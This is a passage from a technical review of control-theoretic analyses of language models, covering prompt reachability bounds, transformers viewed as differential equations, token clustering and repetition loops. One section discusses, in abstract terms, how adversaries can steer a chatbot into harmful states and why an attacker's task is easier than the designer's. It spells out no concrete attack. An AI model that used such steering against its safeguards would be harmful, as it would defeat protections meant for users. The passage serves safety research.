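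Suppose someone wants the layer to produce certain output vectors for the tokens of the given text. Run the layer without a prompt, and let rᵢ be the length of the part of token i's output that is perpendicular to the desired outputs. The desired outputs are unreachable with k prompt tokens if, for any i,

rᵢ > k γᵢ, where γᵢ = e^α σᵥ M / gᵢ

M is the greatest length allowed for a prompt token's vector. σᵥ is the largest *singular value* of the value matrix, which is the greatest factor by which this matrix can stretch a vector. α, calculated from the singular values of the query and key matrices, limits the score that a prompt token can get. (It is unrelated to the α in *GenCtrl*.) gᵢ is the sum of the exponentials of token i's scores for the given text, so it is large when the token already attends strongly to that text.

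For example, let e^α = 2, σᵥM = 3 and gᵢ = 4, so that γᵢ = 1.5, and let rᵢ = 4. The theorem rules out the target for two prompt tokens, because rᵢ = 4 is greater than 2γᵢ = 3. Two prompt tokens can take at most 4/(4 + 4), or half, of the attention. The given text keeps the other half, which leaves an error of 2, and the prompt can cancel at most 3 × ½ = 1.5 of it. Three prompt tokens can take up to 60% of the attention. The error then shrinks to 1.6 and the prompt can contribute up to 1.8, so the theorem no longer rules out the target, though it doesn't show that the target is reachable.

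The formula implies that a larger gᵢ lowers the threshold and excludes more outputs, but the paper's appendix suggests that a larger gᵢ may make outputs easier to reach. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose when a matrix has a few large singular values and many small ones, and that the theorem leaves out the nonlinear parts of a transformer. They describe extending the theorem to several layers as an open problem.

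Nosrati and colleagues present the prompts found by search as a lower bound on the reachable set and the attention theorem as an upper bound. Both bounds are correct, but they apply to different sets. The search results concern tokens produced by a whole model, while the theorem concerns vectors produced by one layer, so comparing the two doesn't show how much remains unknown.

### One prompt for many texts

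The k-ε measure allows a different prompt for each case, but a company's system prompt has to work for whatever its customers type, which is much harder. A hundred questions with one-token answers have about 10^470 possible lists of answers in GPT-2's vocabulary, but there are only about 10^47 ten-token prompts. Under greedy decoding each prompt produces one list, so ten-token prompts can produce only a tiny fraction of the lists.

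Yu and colleagues prove that, for certain sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can give every possible set of answers if the length of the prompt may grow only as a polynomial in the length of the answers. They also find that a prompt much shorter than the task rarely makes a model succeed if it fails without one. A much longer prompt tends to outweigh the question, so that the model copies the same answer from the prompt for all questions with the same length and last token. They recommend making the prompt's length roughly proportional to that of the answers.

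However, most of the lists in such a count are arbitrary, and nobody wants them. The short prompt "Translate into French" specifies millions of answers because the model has already learned the task's regularity. The theorem limits what prompts can do in general, but it has little bearing on the tasks people care about.

A similar limit applies to *soft prompts*, which use freely chosen vectors in place of the embeddings of actual tokens. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) examines whether one soft prompt can make a single layer produce the right outputs for two texts that share a token. It concludes that the accessible outputs form "more or less a hyperplane" of all possible outputs. A hyperplane has one dimension fewer than the space around it, like a plane in three-dimensional space, so a randomly chosen target will almost certainly lie outside it.

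### Controllability over meanings

Soatto and colleagues claim that a user can steer a well-trained chatbot to any meaning. They define a *meaning* as a set of sentences that a chosen classifier treats as equivalent, so "The shop is shut" and "The store is closed" could have the same meaning. They call a sentence meaningful if someone could assemble it from pieces of text on the internet, and a model well trained if every sentence it produces with more than some minimum probability is meaningful.

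The proof models a conversation turn by turn and assumes that, with the rest of the conversation fixed, each possible reply comes from exactly one user message. The user can then work out which message to send at each turn, and so control the most recent stretch of the conversation.

This assumption is hard to connect with real models. Soatto and colleagues postulate that, at the level of meanings, the step from one state of the conversation to the next is effectively one-to-one and covers every meaning. They call the postulate the "most fragile element" of their analysis and consider a test infeasible at present. The postulate also assumes a large part of the conclusion, because it grants that every meaning can be reached with some input. Their definition of a well-trained model doesn't guarantee this, since a chatbot that replied "Good morning" to everything would satisfy the definition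 even though no user could steer it.

Bhargava and colleagues object that restricting the analysis to meaningful sentences excludes unusual inputs and outputs. Soatto and colleagues themselves say that the reachable set is unpredictable when the input is gibberish. This is a serious gap for safety, since an attacker can type gibberish. The token-based measure, however, counts "shut" and "closed" as different targets, which hardly any user would. A measure that allowed arbitrary inputs but judged outputs by their meaning would be more useful than either. *GenCtrl* comes close to this when it scores a whole story for formality.

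### Choosing the weights over depth

Much stronger controllability theorems exist for a different input, the weights. They mostly come from continuous-time models, in which a depth t that runs from 0 to T replaces the count of layers. Geshkovski, Rigollet and Ruiz-Balet (2024), in *Measure-to-measure interpolation using Transformers*, represent each token as a point on a sphere, in line with the effect of normalisation, and let it move according to

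dxᵢ/dt = P [ V(t) aᵢ(t) + W(t) (U(t) xᵢ + b(t))₊ ]

Here aᵢ is the attention-weighted average of all the tokens, the second term represents the small network that processes each token separately, and the subscript + means that negative entries become zero. P removes any part of the velocity that would take the point off the sphere. The control input consists of V, W, U, b and a matrix B that determines the attention scores, all of which may vary with depth.

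The task is to move N different inputs to N different targets with one schedule of weights. Each input and each target is a distribution of points, and a text is a special case. The theorem guarantees that a suitable schedule exists in three or more dimensions, for any T and any margin of error, under three conditions. The inputs together must leave some spot on the sphere empty, the targets must do the same, and it must be possible to turn each input into its target without splitting any point. Texts meet these conditions if each input has the same number of distinct points as its target, and the match can then be exact.

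The proof constructs the schedule by first separating the inputs so that no two overlap on the sphere. It then finds a similar separation for the targets, moves the separated inputs onto the separated targets, and reverses the targets' separation to reach the original targets. Separating overlapping inputs requires attention, which makes a word's velocity depend on the neighbouring words. The word "bank" starts from the same embedding in "river bank" and "bank account", so if its velocity depended only on its own position, it would end up in the same place in both.

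In the construction, the weights stay constant between switches, and the number of switches roughly indicates how many layers a real network would need. If each target is a single point, this number grows in proportion to d · N, where d is the number of dimensions and N is the number of texts. For 1,000 texts and the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, d · N is 768,000, while the model has 12 layers. Geshkovski and colleagues believe their count leaves much room for improvement. They expect the result to hold for suitable discrete versions with small steps, but don't prove it.

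Results of this type don't require continuous depth. *Universal Approximation of Measure-to-Measure Operators by Pushforwards* (2026) proves that transformers with discrete layers can approximate any continuous map from distributions to distributions on suitable sets of inputs. The differential equation helps with the construction because it can be run backwards in time.

Alcalde, Ji and Zuazua (2026), in *Reachability and asymptotics of Gaussian Transformer dynamics*, study a simpler case in which they can describe the reachable set exactly. They assume that the tokens follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and that the network that processes each token is linear. The distribution then stays Gaussian, and only its mean and its spread need tracking. In one dimension the variance s follows

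ds/dt = 2as + 2vbs²

where a, v and b are the weights. If s is zero, it stays zero, which means that tokens in the same place can never separate. In several dimensions the number of independent directions in which the tokens spread can't change either. Apart from this restriction, weights that vary with depth can reach any Gaussian target exactly.

Constant weights give less control. With a = 1 and vb = −0.5, any positive initial variance tends to 2. With a = 0 and vb = 0.5, a variance that starts at 1 becomes infinite at t = 1. Real transformers have normalisation layers, which this model omits.

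### When the weights are fixed

A theorem about choosing weights describes what training could achieve. It doesn't apply to prompting, because someone writing a prompt can't change the weights and can choose only some of the starting points.

The continuous model rarely offers a way around this, even though the equation of Geshkovski and colleagues is invertible. With fixed weights, exactly one starting arrangement leads to any given final arrangement, and the designer can find it by running the equation backwards. But that arrangement would almost never include the user's text, which the designer can't change, and its points wouldn't normally coincide with the embeddings of actual tokens.

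Soft prompts remove the second obstacle, but the user's text is still in the input. If the prompt has fewer vectors than the text, it has too few adjustable numbers to move all the text's vectors to arbitrary places. This may not matter much in practice, because the next token depends only on the last vector. Several papers prove that soft prompts can make a transformer approximate any function in some broad class. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) points out that these proofs rely on specially chosen weights, which training may never produce. It instead studies transformers with random, untrained weights, which avoids the special choice but still doesn't address the trained models that people prompt.

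A designer with access to the activations can also modify them directly. In *Mean-field Token Steering*, Haider, Eldesoukey and colleagues (2026) leave the weights unchanged and add a corrective velocity to the tokens throughout the depth of the network. They derive the correction that brings the whole population of tokens to a chosen arrangement with the least effort, and in their numerical experiments the tokens reach the target exactly. Using this for alignment would also require knowing which arrangement corresponds to the desired behaviour.

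### Easy to steer well, easy to steer badly

If one prompt makes a model refuse a dangerous request and another makes it comply, both answers are in its reachable set. Making a model more controllable by prompts therefore helps anyone who can write a prompt, whatever their intentions. Soatto and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their result and warn that an adversary could steer a controllable chatbot into any state.

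The attacker also has an easier task than the designer, who needs instructions that hold up against nearly everything users might type. The attacker needs only one text that defeats them. The limits on what one prompt can do for many texts therefore mostly affect the designer. The k-ε measure allows a separate prompt for each case, which is closer to the attacker's situation, so a score of 97% shouldn't reassure a designer.

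A designer wants a model that responds well to the designer's own inputs and has few harmful outputs that anyone else's inputs can reach. Soatto and colleagues formulate this as a contest in which the user tries to bring the chatbot into a toxic state in as few turns as possible. The designer adds a further input, such as a reminder in the prompt, to delay this for as long as possible while changing harmless conversations as little as possible. They don't expect a computationally feasible solution for large models without strong simplifying assumptions. They also argue that a chatbot trained only on harmless text would be worse at recognising the states it should avoid, and that an adversary would need as many turns or fewer to bring it into one.

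Cheng and colleagues suggest using their method to estimate reachable sets under adversarial inputs. That could reveal harmful outputs that are easy to reach, but an attacker may use inputs unlike those in the sample. Ruling out a particular harmful output would require an upper bound for the whole model, but the attention theorem covers only one layer.

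## Layers as time: whether a transformer approximates a differential equation

The strongest controllability theorems treat a network's depth as continuous, but transformers in practice have a fixed number of separate layers. The theorems apply to these models only to the extent that their layers approximate the solution of a differential equation.

### The derivation and how little it proves

A residual layer's update x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + g(x(ℓ), ℓ) is exactly an Euler step of length one for the equation dx/dt = g(x, t), where t counts layers. This is true of every residual network, trained or untrained, so we learn little from it about a particular one. We can write any map F as F(x) = x + (F(x) − x) and call F(x) − x a velocity.

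A layer that adds g(x) to its input x takes an Euler step of size one for the equation dx/dt = g(x), but it approximates the equation only if that step lands near the true solution. If x is a single number and g(x) = −0.1x, the layer turns 1 into 0.9, close to the 0.905 that the equation gives after one unit of time. If g(x) = −2x, the layer turns 1 into −1, whereas the equation gives 0.135 and can never reach a negative value from 1.

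A deep residual network does not always approximate a differential equation. In *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022) trained 300-layer residual networks to compute a function of one variable and, separately, its negative. The paths of different inputs through the layers were smooth and never crossed for the first function, but were jagged and crossed for the second. Solutions of a well-behaved differential equation cannot cross.

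A transformer layer also differs from the differential equation because it applies attention first and then runs the small per-token network on the result, while the equation adds both velocities at the same point. The difference shrinks with the square of the step length, so it is negligible for short steps, but it is not guaranteed to be small at a step length of one.

### Small updates and smooth weights

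A limit is a statement about a family of networks with more and more layers. For N layers, Sander and colleagues write

x(n+1) = x(n) + (1/N) · f(x(n), θ(n))

where θ(n) stands for the weights of layer n. If f stays about the same size as N grows, each update shrinks while the total movement stays bounded. For a single network the factor 1/N is only bookkeeping, because one can multiply f by N to cancel it. The condition that has content for an existing model is that its measured updates are small, in the sense that the velocity hardly changes within one step.

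Small updates at each layer do not guarantee that a network approximates the differential equation obtained by interpolating its weights. Suppose a network has N layers, its weight θ alternates between 1 and −1 from layer to layer, and each layer adds θ²/N to the state. Every layer then adds 1/N, so the network adds exactly 1 in total at any depth. In the differential equation, the weight moves linearly between 1 and −1, passing through zero, so θ² averages 1/3 and the equation adds only 1/3 in total. The difference of 2/3 does not shrink as the network gets deeper.

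One could interpolate the updates instead of the weights. All the updates in this example are equal, so the resulting equation adds exactly 1, as the network does. A network therefore doesn't determine a unique differential equation. The researcher has to choose what happens between the layers, and that choice can affect whether the equation matches the network.

Sander and colleagues also prove a positive result for linear layers, where f(x, θ) = θx. If the initial loss (the training error) is small enough and the initial weights of neighbouring layers differ by at most a constant divided by N, the weights stay that close throughout training and approach a smooth function of depth. They stay close because neighbouring layers receive nearly the same correction at each training step. The theorem does not cover ordinary language models, because attention is nonlinear and developers normally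 draw each layer's initial weights independently.

The paper's experiments are consistent with this. Sander and colleagues tried a training method that saves memory by recomputing the activations backwards, as one could for a differential equation. The method failed on a standard 101-layer image classifier but worked for fine-tuning very deep networks that had started with identical weights in every layer.

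### A limit theorem for causal transformers

Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, prove a limit for a design much closer to a language model, with attention to earlier tokens only, per-token networks and normalisation. Their network has M layers that together cover a depth T, so each step has length ε = T/M. The theorem has four main hypotheses:

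- The weights stay within fixed bounds as M grows.
- The normalisation includes a small positive constant that prevents division by zero.
- Every update carries the factor T/M.
- The layers' weights approach a single path θ(t), which changes with depth at a limited rate.

The distance between the network's activations and the solution of the differential equation is then, at every depth, at most

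C · (ε + D)

where D is the difference between the layers' weights and the path θ(t), added up over the whole depth. Because D is a sum over depth, a few unusual layers do no harm in the limit as long as they make up a vanishing share of the network. C doesn't depend on the number of layers, but the theorem gives no numerical value for it, so it can't certify a model with 12 or 100 layers.

Huan and Yuan note that bounded weights alone don't guarantee a limiting path. Without one, a network with short steps still stays close to a differential equation, but the weights in this equation jump at every layer boundary. The equation then has as many separate pieces as the network has layers, and a deeper network may follow a quite different equation. Smooth weights would make the equation simpler than the list of layers it replaces.

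The theorem supports a study of why language models use the middle of a long text less than its beginning and end. Huan and Yuan illustrate the study with controlled simulations, but they do not show that any trained language model satisfies the theorem's hypotheses.

### When the layers are random

Before training, the weights of neighbouring layers are usually unrelated, so a different limit applies. Suppose each of 100 layers pushes an activation by 1/100. If all the pushes point the same way, they add up to 1. If their directions are random and independent, they mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.1, because the total grows with the square root of the number of pushes. With more layers, each pushing by one over the number of layers, this total would shrink toward zero. For 100 random pushes to produce a typical total of 1, each needs a size of 1/√100, or 0.1.

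Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, set out the two cases for a network with L layers:

| Update | Weights | Limit as L grows |
|---|---|---|
| (1/L) · f(x) | The same or smoothly varying across layers | Ordinary differential equation, dx = f(x) dt |
| (1/√L) · V f(x) | A new random matrix V in each layer, with mean zero | Stochastic differential equation, dx = dW f(x) |

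In the second limit, dW stands for the increments of *Brownian motion*, the continuous version of a random walk. The resulting path has no jumps, but it is too jagged to have a velocity at any instant, so methods that rely on dx/dt don't carry over directly, even though time is continuous.

Fedorov and colleagues prove the stochastic limit for transformers that consist only of attention and normalisation, with random value matrices and fixed query and key matrices. Every token in a layer passes through the same random matrix, so all tokens share the same noise. The limit depends on the distribution of the matrix entries only through their variance. The theorem applies to a network before training. For trained networks, they study a mixture in which each layer contributes a regular part of size 1/L and a random part of size 1/√L. They regard this as a first step.

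Starting with identical layers, which would favour a smooth path, can make a model less accurate. In one experiment, Fedorov and colleagues trained an image classifier with 128 attention layers. It was more accurate when each layer's value matrix started with its own random entries than when every layer's value matrix started as the identity matrix. The model was small and had no per-token networks, but the result suggests a reason for developers not to impose smoothness at the start of training.

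### Measurements on trained language models

A layer that takes a short step barely stretches anything. If two activations differ slightly before the layer, they should differ by nearly the same amount after it. Farid measured this stretching in Pythia-70M, which has 6 layers, and Pythia-160M, which has 12, at several points during their training. Both belong to a family of small language models with public training checkpoints. For each layer, Farid estimated the largest factor by which it stretches a small disturbance, divided this by the growth in the activations' overall length, and took the logarithm. A value of 0 means no extra stretching. The results are averages over eight prompts of 16 tokens:

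| | Pythia-70M, untrained | Pythia-70M, trained | Pythia-160M, untrained | Pythia-160M, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra stretching per layer (logarithm) | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| The same as a factor | 2.1 | 10 | 1.8 | 8.8 |
| Stretching by the whole stack, per layer (logarithm) | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Coherence κ | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

Farid made these measurements to see how training changes a model's sensitivity, but they are also evidence about the length of the steps. After training, a typical layer stretches its most sensitive direction about nine or ten times more than it lengthens the activations, which is far from a short step. Suppose a layer multiplies a number by 10, so that its update is g(x) = 9x. Treating this update as the velocity gives dx/dt = 9x, which would multiply the number by about 8,100 in one unit of time. The equation dx/dt = 2.3x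 would multiply it by about 10. So strong stretching rules out the usual reading, in which the layer's update is the velocity, but not every differential equation.

However, the measurement uses the most sensitive direction in each layer, and the activations of ordinary text may move mostly in less sensitive directions. The coherence κ compares the stretching by the whole stack with the stretching that would result if every layer passed its most stretched direction on to the next. In that case κ would be 1. κ falls during training, which is consistent with neighbouring layers acting less and less alike. A smooth flow that rotates the activations could also lower κ, so its fall is weaker evidence than the stretching itself.

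The paths of actual texts look more orderly. Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (*Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, 2024) cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of 50-token pieces and ran them through GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and activations of 1,024 numbers. They followed the last token's activation from layer to layer. The paths stayed close together. About 256 directions per layer were enough to recover most of the model's output distribution, and these directions rotated slowly with depth.

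They then predicted the activation at a later layer from that at an earlier one with a single rule for all texts, which rotates and stretches the activation and adds random noise:

x(t+τ) = A(t, τ) x(t) + w(t, τ)

Each entry of w has mean zero and variance of about 0.64 · e^(0.18(t+τ)). The model is deterministic here, so the noise represents everything the linear rule misses, including what attention brings in from other tokens. Sarfati and colleagues interpolated A between layers to turn the rule into a stochastic differential equation, and simulated paths from layer 12 to layer 16 closely reproduced the real distribution of activations. The rule failed for a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, so the pattern comes from training and not just from the architecture.

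This is probably the best evidence that a continuous equation can summarise the layers of an existing language model, but it concerns the distribution over many texts. For a single text, the equation gives a range of possible paths, while the model follows one. Sarfati and colleagues call the extension to continuous time artificial and say positions between layers have no interpretive value.

The noise formula also does not fit well with a continuous path. Its variance depends on the target layer, not on the number of layers crossed, so a prediction from layer 12 to 13 is off by as much as one from layer 3 to 13. On a path without jumps, the error should shrink as the interval gets shorter. The noise that the differential equation adds over one layer has only about a sixth of the fitted variance, before any stretching by the drift. Much of what a layer does to an individual text therefore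 still looks like a separate step.

There is less evidence on whether the weights change smoothly with depth. In *Neural ODE Transformers*, Tong, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) compared the eigenvalues of attention matrices across layers, which indicate how strongly a matrix acts along certain directions. They saw no clear pattern from layer to layer in ordinary transformers. This counts against smooth weights, but not decisively against smooth updates, because two layers can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, and their weights would then look unrelated.

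### Models built from a differential equation

Researchers can also design a transformer to follow a differential equation. Such a design shows that a transformer can behave this way, but it is little evidence about how ordinarily trained models behave.

*N-ODE Transformer* (2020), an early example, replaces the layers of an encoder, a transformer that reads a whole text at once, with a differential equation. A numerical solver sets its own steps and takes more of them for inputs whose trajectories are harder to approximate. The design does not generate text, because the solver would use different depths for each new token, and the program would have to interpolate the earlier tokens' activations at depths where it had never computed them.

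Tong and colleagues built a text generator in which a small network produces the weights for any depth t. They compared it with ordinary transformers by *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which a model is undecided, so lower is better. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the results were:

| Size | Ordinary transformer | Continuous-depth model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-small | 22.60 | 22.06 |
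| GPT-medium | 17.85 | 17.67 |
| GPT-large | 15.64 | 15.43 |
| Llama-1B | 10.17 | 9.68 |

At these sizes, weights that vary smoothly with depth therefore need not reduce quality, but constant weights do. On a set of Wikipedia articles, a small model with the same weights in every layer had a perplexity of 36.27, against 22.87 for the ordinary transformer and 22.84 for the continuous-depth one. Theories that assume the same weights at every depth, including some theorems about token clustering, start from a poor description of a good language model.

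Some of the advantage may come from extra capacity. The weight-producing network stores one full-size matrix for each number in an internal list and mixes these matrices in proportions that depend on depth. The best results on OpenWebText needed a list of about 144 numbers, whereas GPT-large has 36 matrices of each type, one per layer. With more stored matrices than layers, the weights can also differ a good deal from one layer to the next while formally remaining a smooth function of depth.

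Changing the number of steps is a better test of continuity. Tong and colleagues trained a model with 18 steps and then fine-tuned it with 9, 12, 18 or 24. With a light form of fine-tuning, the versions with 12, 18 and 24 steps did better than an ordinary 24-layer model. But fine-tuning lets a model adapt to its new steps, so the result is better evidence that the model is flexible than that it originally followed a continuous path.

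Jemley (2026), in *Continuous-Depth Transformers with Learned Control Dynamics*, changes the steps without retraining. The model has 6 layers and about 30 million weights, and a differential equation replaces the two middle layers:

dH/dτ = α F(H, τ, u)

Here H contains the activations, α is a learned scale, and u is a control input that the user sets. Jemley trained the model with four Euler steps and then solved the same equation with a high-precision method. The two paths differed by 0.068%. Jemley calls this comparison a *solver invariance test*. A model that had learned only four useful jumps would fail it, because its output would change when the solver took different steps.

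The test was fairly easy to pass in this case because the scale α started at 0.1 and fell to 0.065, which keeps the steps short, and because F processes each token separately, so the continuous part contains no attention. Jemley's training comparison also lasted only 500 steps and ended at a loss of 6.45, or a perplexity of over 600.

The control input worked on the one sentence Jemley tried. After "The movie was", the model assigned "good" a probability of 98% with u = 1 and "bad" 88% with u = −1. It already assigned "good" 91% with u = 0, so the result for u = −1 is more informative. It is still unclear whether such an input could steer a capable model through longer texts.

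*Unveiling LLM Mechanisms Through Neural ODEs and Control Theory* (Zhang and Dong, 2024) is less relevant to this question than its title implies. It trains a differential equation, separate from the language model, to carry the embedding of a question to the embedding of its answer. A good fit shows that some continuous path connects the two embeddings, but not that the model's layers follow that path.

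### Checking a particular model

An ordinary transformer has no rule for what happens between its layers, so Jemley's test doesn't apply to it directly. A similar check is possible, though. Replace each layer's update with two half-size updates that use the same weights, where the second starts from the result of the first:

y = x + ½ g(x), and then z = y + ½ g(y)

If the layer is a short step, the result of two half steps, z, is almost the same as that of the full step, x + g(x). In the earlier example with g(x) = −0.1x, the full step takes 1 to 0.9 and the two half steps take it to 0.9025. With g(x) = −2x, the full step takes 1 to −1 and the two half steps take it to 0. In a language model, one could compare the final logits produced by the full step and by the half steps. This tests only whether the steps are short. A second check, such as predicting a layer's update from those of its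 neighbours, is needed to test whether the weights or updates change smoothly.

Some parts of a transformer may well approximate a differential equation better than others. Farid's review mentions experiments in which deleting or swapping middle layers did much less damage than changing the first or last ones. Short steps would have this effect, because swapping two of them changes the result only by an amount on the order of the step length squared. But the same thing would happen if the middle layers worked on unrelated features, so the experiments make the middle layers a promising place to look for such an approximation but don't show that it holds there.

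No measurement described here establishes both conditions for a whole language model, and the stretching in Pythia is evidence against the first. Anyone who uses a differential equation in layer time therefore has to verify the approximation for each model and range of layers, to the accuracy the application needs. Without that check, the equation is an analogy, though it can still help researchers choose what to measure. For activation steering, the check should include steered activations, because adding a vector can push the state away from the paths it follows on ordinary text.

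## Stability: clusters, repetition loops and drift over conversations

A differential equation that only roughly describes a model's layers can still suggest where the activations are heading and whether small differences between them grow or shrink. Control engineers call these questions of stability. The same questions arise for generated text and long conversations, which researchers mostly analyse in discrete time.

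### Equilibria, attractors and exponents

An *equilibrium* is a state that a system doesn't leave unless something disturbs it. With the heater at u = 2 and an outdoor temperature of 10 °C, the heated room has an equilibrium at 20 °C. An equilibrium is *Lyapunov stable* if, for any chosen distance, the system stays within that distance of it whenever it starts close enough. It is *asymptotically stable* if the system also returns to it after a small disturbance, as the room does. A marble balanced on top of a ball is at an unstable equilibrium. An attractor can be a single equilibrium or a larger set, such as a cycle, and its *basin* is the set of starting states from which the system approaches it.

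The *Lyapunov exponent* is the average rate at which two nearby paths separate. If two identical rooms start at 20 and 21 °C, the temperature difference shrinks at a rate of 0.2 per hour, so the exponent is −0.2 per hour. A positive exponent means that small differences grow exponentially.

Discrete steps can make a stable process unstable. An Euler step of h hours multiplies the room's distance from equilibrium by 1 − 0.2h. The distance shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, which requires steps shorter than 10 hours. With 12-hour steps, the factor is −1.4, so the computed temperature overshoots equilibrium by more at each step.

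A stable state can be unsafe. When the heater fails in winter, a room has a stable equilibrium at the outdoor temperature, and the pipes freeze. A chatbot that answers every message with the same insult is also stable. A proof of stability therefore helps with alignment only if there is separate evidence that the stable state is good. If the state is bad, the designer wants it to be easy to leave.

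### Attention as a force between particles

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers*, treat tokens as particles on a sphere that attract one another as depth increases:

dxᵢ/dt = P [ Σⱼ e^(β⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩) xⱼ / Σⱼ e^(β⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩) ]

Here ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩ is the inner product, which is 1 for two tokens at the same point and −1 for tokens at opposite points. The number β determines how much extra weight attention gives to similar tokens, and P keeps each token on the sphere. The query, key and value matrices are all the identity, so each token moves towards a weighted average of all the tokens.

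For two tokens on a circle, only the angle θ between them matters, and the equation becomes

dθ/dt = −2 sin θ / (1 + e^(β(1 − cos θ)))

The right-hand side is zero when the tokens coincide (θ = 0) and when they are opposite (θ = 180°). If they start at 90° with β = 0, the angle falls to about 40° after one unit of time and 6° after three. Near θ = 0 the angle shrinks at a rate of 1 for any β, so the merged state is asymptotically stable. The opposite state is unstable because any deviation from 180° grows until the tokens meet.

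With more tokens, all of them still converge to a single point in three or more dimensions, for any β ≥ 0 and almost every starting arrangement. Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, reports that recent work has extended this to the circle. The proof uses an energy that rises as tokens align. The dynamics always increase this energy, so they must approach an arrangement where it is stationary. Every such arrangement except the single cluster, such as the two opposite tokens, has some direction in which the energy can still rise, and only exceptional starting points lead to one of these.

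Geshkovski and colleagues prove that tokens converge exponentially fast if they all start in one hemisphere and the value matrix is the identity, whatever the query and key matrices are. Randomly placed tokens lie in one hemisphere with probability one if there are at least as many dimensions as tokens. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so this holds for up to 768 tokens.

### What the particle model leaves out

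The equation has one attention head and no per-token networks, which Pakniyat notes hold over two-thirds of a transformer's weights outside the embeddings. It also lets every token attend to every other, whereas each token in a text generator attends only to earlier ones. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, also omits normalisation.

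The placement of the normalisation also affects how fast tokens cluster. The equation corresponds to a design that normalises tokens after attention. The GPT and Llama models instead normalise a copy before attention and leave the activation free to grow, so later updates change its direction less and less. Rigollet compares the two designs for tokens that all start at equal angles, with common inner product ρ. In the first design 1 − ρ shrinks like e^(−2t), but in the second it shrinks only like 1/t².

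Random weights can also change where the tokens end up. Fedorov and colleagues prove that with a new random value matrix in each layer, two tokens end up either together or exactly opposite. Depending on β and the number of dimensions, the opposite arrangement can now attract them with positive probability. When Fedorov and colleagues add the noise to the deterministic equation, the tokens still merge into one cluster below a sharp threshold.

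The evidence from real models is mixed. Geshkovski and colleagues ran one Wikipedia paragraph through ALBERT XLarge, a language model that uses the same weights in every layer. The inner products between tokens moved towards 1 over its 24 layers, and moved further when they ran it for 48 layers. But ALBERT is a favourable case, because the theory assumes constant weights.

Farid tested GPT-2 by scaling each token's activation to length one, averaging the results, and measuring the length of the average. This gives 1 if all the tokens point the same way and is near 0 if they point in unrelated directions. Over 20 prompts, a copy of GPT-2 with random weights rose from 0.19 to 0.80 in twelve layers, much as the theory predicts. The trained model's tokens were already aligned at the start, at 0.81, and did not draw steadily closer, with values staying between 0.76 and 0.87. This is evidence against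 progressive merging, but the tokens could still have formed several clusters around a shared direction, which a single average can't detect. Farid suggests that the learned matrices and per-token networks may counteract the attraction, but hasn't tested this.

### Infinite depth and a hundred layers

The theorems describe what happens as depth goes to infinity, so Farid's objection to using long-run concepts for networks with at most about 100 layers applies to them. A single final cluster would also be a strange prediction for a language model, because different texts could not lead to different results.

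One reply is that the approach to the final cluster can be extremely slow. With β = 5 and one unit of time counted as one layer, the two tokens that start 90° apart are still about 72° apart after 12 layers, although the angle is below 2° by layer 20. Tokens that start almost exactly opposite take far longer, because their deviation from 180° grows at a rate of 2/(1 + e^(2β)), which is about 0.00009 per layer for β = 5.

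Such a long-lived but temporary state is called *metastable*. Rigollet describes the general pattern for tokens that start in several well-separated groups. Each group first contracts to a tight cluster in a time roughly proportional to β. The clusters then persist for a time that grows exponentially with β before merging one pair at a time. A model with a limited number of layers might therefore still have several clusters at its last layer, which would preserve differences between tokens.

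This is a more plausible description of real models than the single cluster, but it is hard to test. The results give only the order of magnitude for large β, not a number of layers. A trained model also has no single β, because its learned matrices set the scale of the attention scores separately in each head.

Rigollet presents a theorem about a single attention layer in which the number of tokens n, rather than the depth, goes to infinity. Suppose every pair of tokens has inner product ρ, and β grows as γ log n. If γ is below 1/(1 − ρ), the layer's outputs for different tokens all point in the same direction. If γ is above it, attention leaves the angles between tokens unchanged. For ρ = 0.5 the threshold is γ = 2, and exactly at the threshold the inner product rises from 0.5 to 0.8. This is a reason to scale attention with the logarithm of the text's length, as Qwen and some other long-context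 systems do.

Another way to avoid the limit is the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, which for K layers is

Λ = (1/K) log σ(J_K ⋯ J₁)

where each J is the matrix of derivatives of one layer and σ is the largest factor by which the product stretches a small disturbance. Farid's value of 0.58 per layer for the trained Pythia-160M means that, over 12 layers, the most sensitive disturbance grows about a thousandfold, part of which reflects the growing length of all activations. That sounds alarming, but a language model needs some sensitivity. Adding "not" to a sentence should change what follows, and a network that shrank every difference would predict the same next token for every text. The exponent gives the amount of stretching, and a separate analysis has to establish whether the stretched differences are ones that the designer wants to preserve.

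### Repetition loops in generated text

In token time, the best-studied attractor is the repetition loop. Pakniyat's theorem about greedy decoding doesn't explain the loops that appear within a few hundred tokens. Farid studied these loops by having GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M each continue 40 short prompts for 320 tokens with greedy decoding. In each model, 37 of the 40 runs ended in a loop, typically 22 or 23 tokens long. One GPT-2 run kept repeating "He was a man of great wealth and power."

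How easily the model leaves such a loop depends on the temperature T and on the gap Δ between the logit of the token that continues the loop and that of its best competitor. With a single competitor, the chance of leaving at that token is

1 / (1 + e^(Δ/T))

For a gap of 2, the escape probability is about 12% at T = 1, 1.8% at T = 0.5 and 0.03% at T = 0.25. At low temperatures it is close to e^(−Δ/T), which has the form of the Arrhenius law for the speed of chemical reactions, with the gap Δ as the energy barrier. The measured escape probabilities followed this law, and their slopes gave the gap to within about 6 or 7% in the median loop. The agreement is unsurprising, because the law follows from the formula that converts logits into probabilities.

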